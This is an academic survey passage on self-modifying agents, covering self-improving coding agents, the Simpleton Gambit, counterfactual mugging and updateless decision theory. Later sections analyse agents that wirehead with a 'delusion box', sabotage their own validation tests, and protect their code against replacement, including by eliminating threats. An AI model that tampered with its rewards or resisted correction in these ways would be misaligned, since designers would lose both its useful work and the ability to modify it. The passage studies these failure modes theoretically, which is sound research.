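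An error in the belief is more harmful because it compounds with each step the agent predicts. If the agent's probabilities are off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, its probabilities for what happens over $k$ steps can be off by as much as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

The loss from a wrong discount factor is largest when the agent takes its utility too early. Suppose the agent uses $\gamma=0.9$ when the correct factor is 0.95. With 0.9, the first 6.6 steps carry half of the total weight, so the agent is indifferent between getting utility 1 per step only during that period and getting it only afterwards. With 0.95, the early period carries 29% of the weight and the later one 71%. Choosing the early utility therefore loses 42.7% of the maximum total discounted utility of 20, or about 8.5.

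These losses are bounded, but they can be large even without an unlucky pattern of errors. Tětek and colleagues construct an environment in which the expected loss is a quarter of the worst case when each utility is randomly too high or too low by $\varepsilon$.

### The value of more computing power

An agent with a slow processor would often do better with a faster one, so it should be willing to give something up to get it. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) points out that the agent cannot use the value recursion to work out how much a faster processor is worth. It would have to compute the choices it would make with more computing power on its current slow processor, while the environment keeps changing. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard adds that the recursion also cannot represent damage to the agent, so the agent cannot work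 out how much protecting itself is worth.

Hibbard's alternative is an agent that learns to predict its own value from its past. At time $t$, the agent looks back at each earlier step $i$ and computes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{t-i+1}}\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{j-i}u(h_j).$$

The sum is the discounted utility the agent received from step $i$ to the present. The factor in front scales it up to the value of an infinite future that continues in the same way. The agent adds these past values to its record of percepts and looks for the most probable program that explains the whole record, with a preference for short programs. It then uses this program to predict the value that would follow each next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

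This agent never simulates its future decisions, so it needs no assumptions about what it will be like when it makes them. If earlier upgrades led to higher utility, the program can learn that pattern. Hibbard argues that the self-model is not circular, because an agent with a short history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of itself.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent gets utility 0.5 at every step, for a value of 5. It spends one step, with utility 0, installing a faster processor, and then gets 0.8 at every step. The past value of the installation step is 0 at first, 3.8 one step later and 5.05 the step after that, and it approaches 7.2 as the record gets longer. The agent therefore undervalues the upgrade until it has seen enough of the results.

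An agent that has never upgraded itself has no such record and must generalise from something else. Hibbard gives the example of a chess program. Ferreira found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays, so one can predict the strength of a program that searches deeper before building it. An agent might also learn from improvements it observes in other agents. Such predictions can be wrong, and Hibbard accepts that safety arguments about these agents may have to rely on statistical confidence rather than proof.

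### The best program for a given machine

Another approach is to rank programs instead of actions. Orseau and Ring describe Stuart Russell's definition of bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility. This comparison assumes that the agent takes a default action whenever its program does not finish in time.

Two of the programs for the lever game give the same answers if they have enough time, one by looking them up in a table and the other by applying Bayes' rule. Suppose both start by pulling left, the default action is also to pull left, and the Bayesian program is too slow to finish before the second pull. The Bayesian program then acts as "always left" and is worth 0.95, while the table program answers in time and is worth 1.112. Unlike the turn-taking model, bounded optimality gives the agent a reason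 to prefer the faster program.

Orseau and Ring extend this definition to agents that select their next policy. With a constant discount factor, the value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ that ends in percept $e_0$ is

$$V(\pi,h)=\sum_{(a,\pi')}\pi\bigl((a,\pi')\mid e_0\bigr)\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[u(hae)+\gamma V(\pi',hae)\bigr].$$

This is the realistic value function for the policies with limited time and memory described earlier, which may also randomise. The best initial policy therefore acts well within these limits and chooses successors that do too.

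The definition does not include a method for finding a good successor. No algorithm can find the best initial policy in general, although that policy itself runs within the limits. The definition also leaves Hibbard's question open because the limits are fixed, so an agent can learn to use its processor better but cannot get a faster one.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Developers of self-improving coding agents estimate the value of a change by testing it. A coding agent consists of a language model and the code around it, often called a harness, which supplies the model's prompts, tools and control logic. The agent edits the harness but not the model.

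According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the version of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) with the best benchmark score produces the next version. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) instead keeps an archive of all versions, so the search can return to an earlier one and modify it again. The archive grows into a tree of agents, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as exploring many paths in parallel.

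Both systems use a version's coding score to estimate how well it will improve itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* justifies this by arguing that modifying one's own code is a coding task. But the benchmark tasks may require different skills from improving an agent, and a version with a high score may produce poor successors.

Wang and colleagues designed the Huxley–Gödel Machine to address this mismatch. They treat the search as a decision problem in which the state is the current archive and each action picks a version to modify. The value of an action is the expected score of the agent the search finally returns. A version's own score resembles the utility of the next step alone, since both leave out everything that happens later.

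Their measure of a version's potential is the expected score of the best agent in its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The true expectation is unknown, so they estimate it by pooling test results:

$$\frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests taken by the clade}}.$$

Suppose that version A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 of 10 each, while version B passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 6 and 8. A scores higher than B, but A's clade passes only 12 of 30 tests, while B's passes 18 of 30. The search is therefore more likely to modify B next. It draws a random number for each version from a distribution based on its clade's results and picks the version with the highest draw, so it can still pick versions with few results.

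The search also needs a rule for when to create a new version and when to test an existing one. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test every new version on a batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley–Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and favours versions that have done well. It creates a new version only when $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of existing versions, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. With 800 tests, it creates about 55 versions.

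Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that knew the true clade values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every modification uses the same amount of it. Unlike the agents in the value recursion, this search can return to an earlier version. A bad modification wastes some of the budget, but the old version remains in the archive.

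All three systems started from the same agent, and each had a budget of 800 tests. For each system, the researchers also measured the correlation between its estimate of a version's potential and the best score among that version's descendants.

| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley–Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| Correlation, Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
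| Final score, SWE-bench Verified (start: 40%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours, SWE-bench Verified | Did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| CPU-hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

Both benchmarks consist of coding problems. When computing the correlations for the Huxley–Gödel Machine, the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict. The correlations in the table give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without this weighting, the Huxley–Gödel Machine's advantage on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 compared to 0.444 for SICA.

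The differences in final scores are also small. Scores of 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 tasks correspond to 34 and 32 tasks solved. The saving in computing time is clearer, though part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

In a longer search with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people. The improvement over the starting agent therefore carried over to new tasks, but the new agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent.

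### How far an agent can change and still learn

Each test result comes from a limited set of tasks. The more freely an agent can change itself, the more easily it can find a version that fits those tasks by chance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) determines when this prevents learning.

Suppose an agent learns to classify examples and can also change the class of rules from which it chooses. A class is learnable here if some number of examples is enough to get close to its best rule with high probability, whatever the source of the examples. The VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's capacity, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Classical theory shows that a fixed class is learnable only if its VC dimension is finite.

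For a self-modifying agent, the relevant class is the union of all classes its decision rule could lead it to adopt. The researchers prove that learning guarantees survive self-modification if and only if this union has finite VC dimension.

In their example, the agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree up to $d$ have VC dimension $d+1$. Raising the degree never worsens the fit to existing data, so an agent that rewards a better fit may keep raising it. With $m$ different data points, a polynomial of degree $m-1$ can fit any labels, including random ones. If nothing limits the degree, each change looks like an improvement, but no amount of data guarantees good predictions.

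Limiting each class separately isn't enough, because the union of infinitely many classes can have infinite VC dimension even if each class contains a single rule and so has dimension 0. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore propose that the agent should stay within a family of rules with limited capacity, fixed in advance, and accept a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by more than a set margin. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some amount $\tau$. For example, if the error starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has error 0.10, and $\tau=0.02$, the agent can accept at most 10 changes.

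The agent must not be able to weaken this test, or it could remove the limit by changing the test first. The theorem assumes that examples are independent draws from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions usually affect what it observes next. It also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, and large neural networks often learn well in practice even though their capacity is too high for such guarantees.

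### A first success guarantees nothing about later changes

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study when a coding agent should adopt a change that fixes some failures but might break things that worked. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the improvement on failed tasks as a share of all tasks, and $\delta$ the largest average change allowed on tasks that the agent already solves. The change is certain to help overall if

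$$L>(1-Z)\,\delta.$$

With a failure rate of 20% and $\delta=0.05$, gains on failed tasks alone must add more than 0.04 to the overall score, so the change must fix more than a fifth of the failures.

An agent has to estimate these quantities from tests, and a cautious rule rejects many good changes. Cai and colleagues generated 288 modifications for an agent that solves data science problems. Extra tests suggested that about a third met the target, although the estimates were very uncertain. A validation rule based on 48 tasks accepted only two. Testing also takes more runs as an agent improves. If its score is $u$ below the maximum, the number of runs needed to confirm a further gain grows at least in proportion to $1/u$ in the worst case.

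If every adopted change passes such a rule, the guaranteed gains add up. But there may be no further changes to adopt, and Cai and colleagues prove that no fact about the first change can rule this out. Their proof uses four equally common tasks, of which the initial agent solves only the fourth. The first change lets it solve the first task too, raising its score from 0.25 to 0.5. The new version then proposes a second change. In one case, this change lets it solve the second task and raises its score to 0.75. In the other, neither this change nor any later one has any effect.

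The two cases have the same language model, the same initial agent, the same test results and the same first successor. They differ only in how the code behaves after the second modification. In the policy model, the two interpreters assign the same policy to the first successor's name but different policies to the next one. The proof allows any relationship between code and behaviour, so a theory that restricted this relationship might support stronger predictions. Pooling the results of descendants does not help either, because the two clades have identical results until someone tests the second modification.

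## When the environment responds to the policy itself

Most comparisons so far assumed modification-independence, under which a successor affects the world only through the actions it takes. This assumption fails as soon as someone else can read the agent's program. For example, a lender that inspects a trading program before giving it credit responds to what the program would do as well as to what it has done. In the mildest case, the environment can read the agent's policy but cannot change it.

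### A reward for becoming a simpleton

Orseau and Ring give the environment this read-only access and use it to pose the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers an agent maximal utility forever if it turns itself into a simpleton. In the notation of policy names, a simpleton is a policy that returns the same pair $(\check a_0,p_0)$ after every history, where $p_0$ is its own name. It can't learn, respond to anything or change back.

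Orseau and Ring compare four kinds of agent, which differ mainly in their utility functions. They define these agents in the companion paper (Ring and Orseau), and each definition determines what the environment would have to offer that agent.

| Agent | What has utility | What would tempt it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | A reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, which can happen only once and is worth half as much for each step of delay | Reaching the goal sooner |
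| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next percept | Percepts that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having seen percepts that its initial belief made improbable | Information it could not get by itself |

A reinforcement-learning agent that believes the offer accepts it, because a reward of 1 at every step is the most it can get. A goal-seeking agent that needs ten steps to reach its goal should accept if the environment will bring the goal about in five, because reaching the goal five steps sooner makes it worth 32 times as much. Once the goal is reached, the agent has no further use for the abilities it lost.

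The prediction-seeking agent is even easier to tempt. Its predictions come from a fixed formula in its utility function, so a simpleton that sees the same percept forever still scores 1 at nearly every step. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from seeing the same percept forever, because percepts it was certain to see don't make its history less probable. Ten percepts of 0 or 1 that it considers equally likely would make its history 1,024 times less probable. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau describes a trap in which all observations are the same whatever the agent does. An agent that seeks only to predict its future might enter the trap, but a knowledge-seeking agent gives it no value. The environment could still tempt a knowledge-seeking agent by giving simpletons a lot of new information.

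AlexMennen, in *Simpleton Gambit*, notes that a utility-maximising agent would accept the gambit, and that an agent that accepted a false offer would do very badly. The first point is true by definition, since the gambit offers more utility than any alternative. Leike and colleagues cite Orseau and Ring among the results showing that an agent can avoid harming itself when it can predict the effects of a change. The simpleton's loss is entirely predictable, but the agent accepts it because the gain in utility is larger.

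### A bonus for the worse lever policy

The lever agent can face a small version of the gambit. Suppose the environment adds a bonus $b$ to the first pull if the agent selects $p$, the name of "always left". Without the bonus, $(L,p)$ is worth 0.95 and $(L,q)$, which selects the switching policy, is worth 1.112. With it, $(L,p)$ is worth $0.95+b$, so the agent should select the inferior policy if $b$ exceeds 0.162. A bonus that arrived with the second pull would have to exceed $0.162/0.9=0.18$. (The first step can now have a utility above 1, but dividing every utility by $1+b$ restores the usual scale without changing the ranking.)

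If the bonus is 0.2, selling out is worth 1.15. An agent that doubts the offer should still take it if the probability that the environment will give the bonus is above 0.81. If the environment doesn't give it, the agent loses 0.162.

To cover this case, the value recursion needs only one change: the probability of the next percept becomes $\rho(e\mid h(\check a,p))$, which can depend on the selected name, instead of $\rho(e\mid\check h\check a)$. The agent can still rank its options because the environment receives the name after the agent has chosen it, which makes the bonus a consequence of the action like any other.

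However, two theorems no longer hold. The proof that optimal agents choose good successors compared a bad successor with the original policy and cancelled the immediate utilities. Here the immediate utilities differ by $b$, which can outweigh the later loss. An optimal agent may therefore install a successor that responds to a failure by pulling the same lever again.

Matching self-modifying policies with ordinary ones also fails. An agent that keeps the switching policy's program but pulls left twice behaves like one that selected $p$, yet it gets no bonus, because the bonus requires actually selecting $p$.

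### An environment that pays everyone else

An environment that reads code can also reward agents according to their initial code. For any code $c$, there is an environment that gives utility 0 at every step to an agent whose initial code was $c$, and utility 1 at every step to any other agent. With $\gamma=0.9$, every other agent gets a total discounted utility of 10, including agents that take exactly the same actions as $c$. Because such an environment exists for every code, no agent does best in every environment.

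Different policies also do better in different ordinary environments. "Always left" does better than the switching policy if the left lever is good, and worse if it is bad. But an agent that knew which lever was good could pull it, whereas an agent with code $c$ gains nothing from knowing that it is in the hostile environment. In Leike and Hutter's punishing environment, an agent could at least avoid punishment by following the prescribed policy.

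If the environment checks the agent's present code instead of its initial code, the agent can escape by modifying itself. It can add a meaningless comment to its program on the first step, losing one unit of utility and collecting 9 afterwards. If the environment compared policies instead of code, the successor would have to act differently after at least one history, even if that history never occurs.

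These environments don't show that $c$ makes bad decisions, because each has a mirror image that rewards only agents that started with $c$. Under a belief that gives both environments equal weight, every agent has an expected value of 5. An agent can therefore be best on average under a given belief, even though no agent can be best in every environment.

Randomising, which gains nothing in the ordinary model, can also help here. Suppose the environment reads the agent's policy before each pull and puts the payout behind the lever the policy will not choose. Every deterministic policy gets 0. If the environment cannot predict a coin toss, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its lever wins half the time, for an expected total of 0.95 over two pulls. Orseau mentions in Muehlhauser's interview that deterministic policies are not always optimal when the environment has access to the agent's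 memory.

### A trade that requires a rewrite

Nate Soares devised a game that rewards self-modification without singling out one agent. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid world whose robots run programs stored in numbered registers. One robot, Rob, carries cargo worth \$1, and another, Omega, carries cargo worth \$100. The game lasts five steps, and Rob's score is the value of what it has brought home by the end.

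Omega will swap cargoes on the third step if it can verify that Rob will keep its side of the bargain. Simulating Rob's whole program would take too much work, so Omega inspects only the first eight registers. They must contain a short program, in a prescribed form, that drops Rob's cargo on the next step and does nothing else. Afterwards, Rob can reload its old plans, pick up the \$100 cargo on the fourth step and return home on the fifth.

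A small hard-coded program wins this game. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, can never win it, even with repeated play. Omega inspects the registers that hold AIXItl's program, but AIXItl's decisions control only Rob's output register. AIXItl also assumes that it will remain AIXItl, so it cannot represent the required change.

Critics replied that the fault lies in how AIXItl is connected, and that connecting its output to its program registers would let it rewrite itself. Soares answered that the result would no longer be AIXItl after the first step, so proofs about AIXItl, such as the proof that its model of the environment improves with experience, would not apply. One critic proposed saving a backup of the agent, running whatever program it writes, and then restoring the agent from the backup. To the agent, each rewrite would then be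 a single long action.

The model with policy names can handle this game. One available action puts Rob in position and selects a program that Omega will accept, and the recursion includes the \$100 among that action's consequences. But Omega's test is stricter than a test of behaviour, because it would reject a program that made the same trade but was written differently.

An environment may also respond to a trace of the agent's computation without reading any code. In another of Soares's games, Rob and Omega each get 2 if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but finding out how takes a long calculation that heats up its processor. Omega detects the heat and defects, leaving each of them with 1. Rob should therefore avoid the calculation, but AIXItl cannot, because it runs through a vast number of programs before every action.

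### Payments for what the agent would have done

In the gambit and in Botworld, the agent chooses and the environment then reads the choice. The difficulty is greater when a payment depends on what the agent would do after a history that does not occur.

The ordinary model lets an agent choose its whole policy at the start or choose each action when the time comes, with the same result. To see why, take a policy $\pi$ and a history $h$ of length $t$ that $\pi$ can produce. The policy's value at the start is

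$$V^{\pi}(\epsilon)=C+\gamma^{t}\rho^{\pi}(h)\,Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h)).$$

$C$ collects the utility from the steps up to $h$ and from every course of events that does not pass through $h$. Neither $C$ nor the probability of reaching $h$ depends on what the policy does at $h$, so a better action at $h$ always makes the policy better. In the lever game, switching at L0 instead of staying adds 0.162 to the value at the start.

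If the environment reads the policy, $C$ may also depend on the action at $h$. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives a case where this dependence reverses the choice. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for \$100. On heads, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

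Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5\times10{,}000-0.5\times100=4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Once tails has come up, paying is worth −\$100 and refusing is still worth 0. The 5,000 in the first calculation belongs to $C$, which an agent that has seen tails leaves out. The prize is so large that paying would be the better policy even if heads had a probability of only 1%, since $0.01\times10{,}000$ is a dollar more than $0.99\times100$.

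An agent that knew about the arrangement before the toss could commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract to forfeit \$1,000 if it refuses to pay. A self-modifying agent could select a successor that pays. Agents with inconsistent discounting, discussed earlier, also had reason to bind their later selves, but here the agent's utility function and discounting never change, and the conflict between its earlier and later selves comes from learning how the coin landed.

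Nesov rules out this remedy by having the agent learn of the deal too late, and rules out reputation as a reason to pay by having the offer made only once. If the game were repeated, even an agent that considered only the future might pay. Suppose that refusing once would end the offers for good, and that $\gamma=0.9$. Paying \$100 would then preserve future rounds worth $9\times4{,}950=44{,}550$ dollars.

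Causal decision theory counts only what an action can cause, while evidential decision theory treats the agent's own action as evidence about the world. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both recommend refusing the single offer, and updateless decision theory recommends paying.

### Choosing the whole mapping at once

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory and later revised it. In the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent that receives an input chooses its output by asking which choice would have the best results overall, judged by the belief it held before any input. It pays Omega, because having "pay" as the entry for tails is worth \$4,950. The revision, UDT 1.1, selects a complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up the output for the input it has received. In the notation used here, with $W(\pi)$ for the expected utility of having policy $\pi$,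 it computes

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}W(\pi)$$

and takes the action $\pi^*(h)$. The agent still responds to what it observes, because the history is the policy's input. At the levers it switches after a failure, like any other optimal agent.

Dai made the revision because of a coordination problem. Suppose one copy of an agent receives the input 1 and another receives 2, and each must answer A or B without communicating. They get utility 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they match. With UDT 1.0, each copy has to work out what the other will do. If both reason the same way about which letter is better, they give the same answer and get 0.

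With UDT 1.1, each copy compares the four possible mappings from numbers to actions. "1 to A, 2 to B" and "1 to B, 2 to A" both have utility 1, and a shared tie-breaking rule selects one of them. Each copy then looks up its own number in that mapping and takes the corresponding action.

| Problem | Choose each action after updating on the history | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers | 1.112 | 1.112 | 1.112 |
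| Counterfactual mugging, judged before the toss | \$0 | \$4,950 | \$4,950 |
| Two copies that reason alike and must differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing each entry of the policy separately works if $W(\pi)$ is a sum of terms that each depend on only one entry. Counterfactual mugging has this form, since only the entry for tails matters. The coordination problem does not, because the value of answering A to input 1 depends on the answer to input 2.

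Defenders of UDT 1.0 point out that an agent could solve the coordination problem if its assumptions about its own program implied that it answers B to input 2. It would then answer A to input 1. Critics call this cheating, because whoever supplied those assumptions had already chosen the mapping. The example shows that a successful UDT 1.0 agent exists, but not how to build one without solving the problem first.

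UDT 1.1 can require much more computation than the ordinary recursion. For five lever pulls, the recursion needs 682 Q-values, two at each of 341 histories. A UDT 1.1 agent that cannot break $W$ into smaller parts may have to compare all $2^{31}$, or more than two billion, deterministic ways to respond to the possible sequences of percepts.

### Should the agent pay?

Nesov makes the case for refusing as strong as possible. The agent knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring it nothing. He adds that the coin may be deterministic, in which case no copy of the agent gets the prize in a parallel world either. People's intuitions depend on the framing, according to LessWrong's entry on the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega were a familiar part of the world and often made such offers.

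A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives an everyday version. A sweepstakes company comes to your house selling its last two tickets for \$100 each, one of which will win \$10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his \$100 back. One reader would repay him because the ticket was worth \$5,000 when he bought it. Others object that repaying Bob also preserves a friendship, and that Bob might have handed over the prize even to someone who would not have repaid him. The friendship makes repaying Bob easier to justify than paying Omega, but the chance that he would have handed over the prize anyway makes it harder, because Omega gives its prize only to agents that would have paid.

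The main argument for paying is that agents disposed to pay do better on average, and an agent has that disposition only if it pays when asked. Someone who refuses can reply that an agent can consistently care only about outcomes that are still possible. On this view, the disposition was worth \$4,950 before the toss, but that gives the agent no reason to pay now.

A symmetric version of the problem challenges this answer. Omega asks for \$100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays \$10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays is certain to gain \$9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing, so the advantage of paying no longer depends on averaging a real loss with an unreal gain. But once the coin has landed, refusing still leaves the agent \$100 better off, whatever its policy says for the other side. The policy's two entries are like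 the two players' choices in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that chooses the whole policy at once can choose cooperation for both.

Another objection introduces a second predictor, No-mega, which pays \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability $x$ and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4{,}950\,(1-x)$ dollars and a policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000\,x$, so paying is better only if $x$ is below about 0.33. If $x$ is 0.4, an agent that chooses its policy in advance will refuse to pay Omega even after it opens the box and sees that No-mega was never inside.

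An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the predictor that actually appeared, as some commenters do, because it keeps using the probabilities it had before the box was opened. A better reply is that an agent has no more reason to expect a hidden No-mega than a hidden predictor with the opposite rule, so the two roughly cancel out. But this is a claim about the agent's prior, and an updateless agent's choice of policy continues to depend on that prior even if it is mistaken. An agent that updates before choosing each action can correct a mistaken prior as evidence comes in.

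## When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the models so far, an agent that selected a successor always got that successor. The environment could sometimes read the agent's program, as in the Simpleton Gambit, but could not change it. A real program is stored in hardware that people or accidents can alter. Ring and Orseau therefore let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The agent proposes its next code, and the environment determines what that code will be.

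Each action $a$ now includes a proposed code $c'$ along with the world action. The percept consists of an observation $o$ and the code $c$ that will run next. With a constant discount factor in place of their more general weights, the initial code chooses the action with the highest value

$$Q(ha)=\sum_{(o,c)}\rho\bigl((o,c)\mid ha\bigr)\,\bigl[u(h')+\gamma\,Q(h'\,c(h'))\bigr],\qquad h'=ha(o,c).$$

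As in the realistic value function, the code in control at each step supplies the next action. But that code is now $c$, from the percept, instead of $c'$, which the agent proposes in its action. The proposal matters only because it influences what the environment returns. If the agent is certain that $c$ will equal $c'$, the recursion gives the same values as before.

### How death enters the recursion

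An agent effectively dies when the environment returns code that does nothing useful, so the recursion needs no separate term for death. Suppose the button-pressing agent gets utility 1 for each press, and at each step the environment has a 5% chance of replacing its code with code that rests forever. Pressing at every step is then worth $1/(1-0.9\times0.95)\approx6.9$ instead of 10. Suppose the agent could instead use one step, with utility 0, to build a shield that removes all later risk. Building the shield would be worth $0.9\times0.95\times10=8.55$, so the agent builds it, even though only button presses give it utility. If the risk were 1% per step, the agent would keep pressing, because pressing would be worth about 9.2 and building the shield about 8.9.

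Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as receiving no more percepts. Its probability after $ha$ is the amount by which the percept probabilities fall short of 1, $1-\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)$. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death like a permanent state with reward 0. If all other rewards are positive, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If a designer subtracts a constant that makes all those rewards negative, the same agent seeks death. In the ordinary model, the subtraction changes nothing because every policy loses the same amount, but here an agent stops losing the constant when it dies.

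AIXI must also learn how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk it faces approaches zero as it survives longer, whatever the true risk. Every percept is evidence of safety, and an agent that dies can't observe its own death as evidence of danger. AIXI may still believe that actions it doesn't take would be fatal.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau also give the agent control over its own percepts. Each action includes a small program $d$, and when the world produces observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$. They call the mechanism that runs this program a delusion box. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives a physical example. An agent that gets rewards when smiling faces appear on its video input could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera.

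A delusion box changes the input to an agent's utility function but not the function itself. A realistic reward-seeking agent rejects harmful changes to its utility function, but it has no such reason to reject a box that sets every reward to 1, because its present utility function gives the result a perfect score. Goal preservation therefore doesn't prevent delusion, and Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's proofs wouldn't either.

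Let $p$ be the probability, by the agent's own belief, that it has a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Setting the reward to 1 is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if the agent would get the highest reward in a world without a box. Using the box is better when

$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r=0.68$, the threshold is about 0.76. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about the other agents that they offered the Simpleton Gambit.

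| Agent | What it makes the box produce | When it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward 1, with other information unchanged | $p$ is above $1/(2-\bar r)$ |
| Goal-seeking | The shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal | $p$ is above $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of steps saved |
| Prediction-seeking | A series that is easy to predict | It is convinced that the box exists |
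| Knowledge-seeking | Nothing in particular | Never for long |

A goal-seeking agent that can fake success in 3 steps, but would need 10 to actually achieve it, uses the box if $p$ exceeds 1/128. Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace everything they see, so they no longer observe the world.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard points out that these are not complete proofs. The arguments assume the agent has already explored enough to make $p$ as high as necessary, and the one about knowledge-seeking covers only an agent that knows its true environment.

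Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their version seeks percepts that it considered improbable, and random noise provides an endless supply of these. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts such agents from learning which environment they are in. In a grid world from *AIXIjs* (2017), two agents of this type started next to a tile that emitted random percepts, and they stopped exploring and watched it. A third agent, which sought changes in its beliefs about the environment, explored normally.

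Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the agent's learned model of the world instead of on its percepts. In his example, the world has three hidden on-off variables that usually follow a cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of them and gets utility 1 for matching the third. It could overwrite both observations, but Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't, because it would lose track of the cycle and make worse guesses. If the cycle never slipped, the agent would eventually stop needing its observations and would lose this reason not to overwrite them.

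*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead restricts which actions an agent may take. The agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. It has one set of probabilities for the reward it will observe in a given state, and another for the reward that the unknown function would give that state. It may take an action only if the two agree in every state that the action might produce. Suppose a chess agent gives a position a 50% chance of counting as a win, but is certain that a tampered sensor would report one. The probabilities disagree, so the agent may not tamper with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that, when choosing a single action, an agent restricted in this way maximises the state's expected utility under its current beliefs about the unknown function. They leave open how designers can reliably make the two sets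 of probabilities agree when nobody has tampered with the sensor.

### From seeking reward to seeking survival

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent described earlier, which gets utility only while its code is unchanged. In the special case they consider, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a simpleton that makes the box produce reward 0. The box can change the reward while passing on all other information, so the agent can delude itself and still watch for danger.

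The original code sets the reward to 1 as long as it is in control, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which makes the two agents' utilities equal. The reward-seeking agent can now earn its reward without doing anything for its designers, so its only remaining problem is to stop the environment from changing its code.

This argument applies to agents that know their environment, although Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly in the long run. It also depends on what the replacement code does. The reward-seeking agent protects its code only to keep the box at the right setting, so it would lose nothing if the replacement also set the reward to 1. The survival agent would still lose all its utility.

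Using the box blinds the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents to threats, so they might first try to make it safe to use the box, for instance by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay intact, but survival alone gives it no new knowledge, so the agent doesn't reduce to a survival agent.

Even a survival agent may miss information it needs. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough of these deletions, the agent never tries the action again. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent won't find out.

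### When the stored history can change

A policy takes the history as its input, but a physical agent can only use the record of that history in its memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment change this record but not the agent's code. The policy then returns $\pi(m)$, where $m$ is the present memory, whether or not $m$ matches the actual history.

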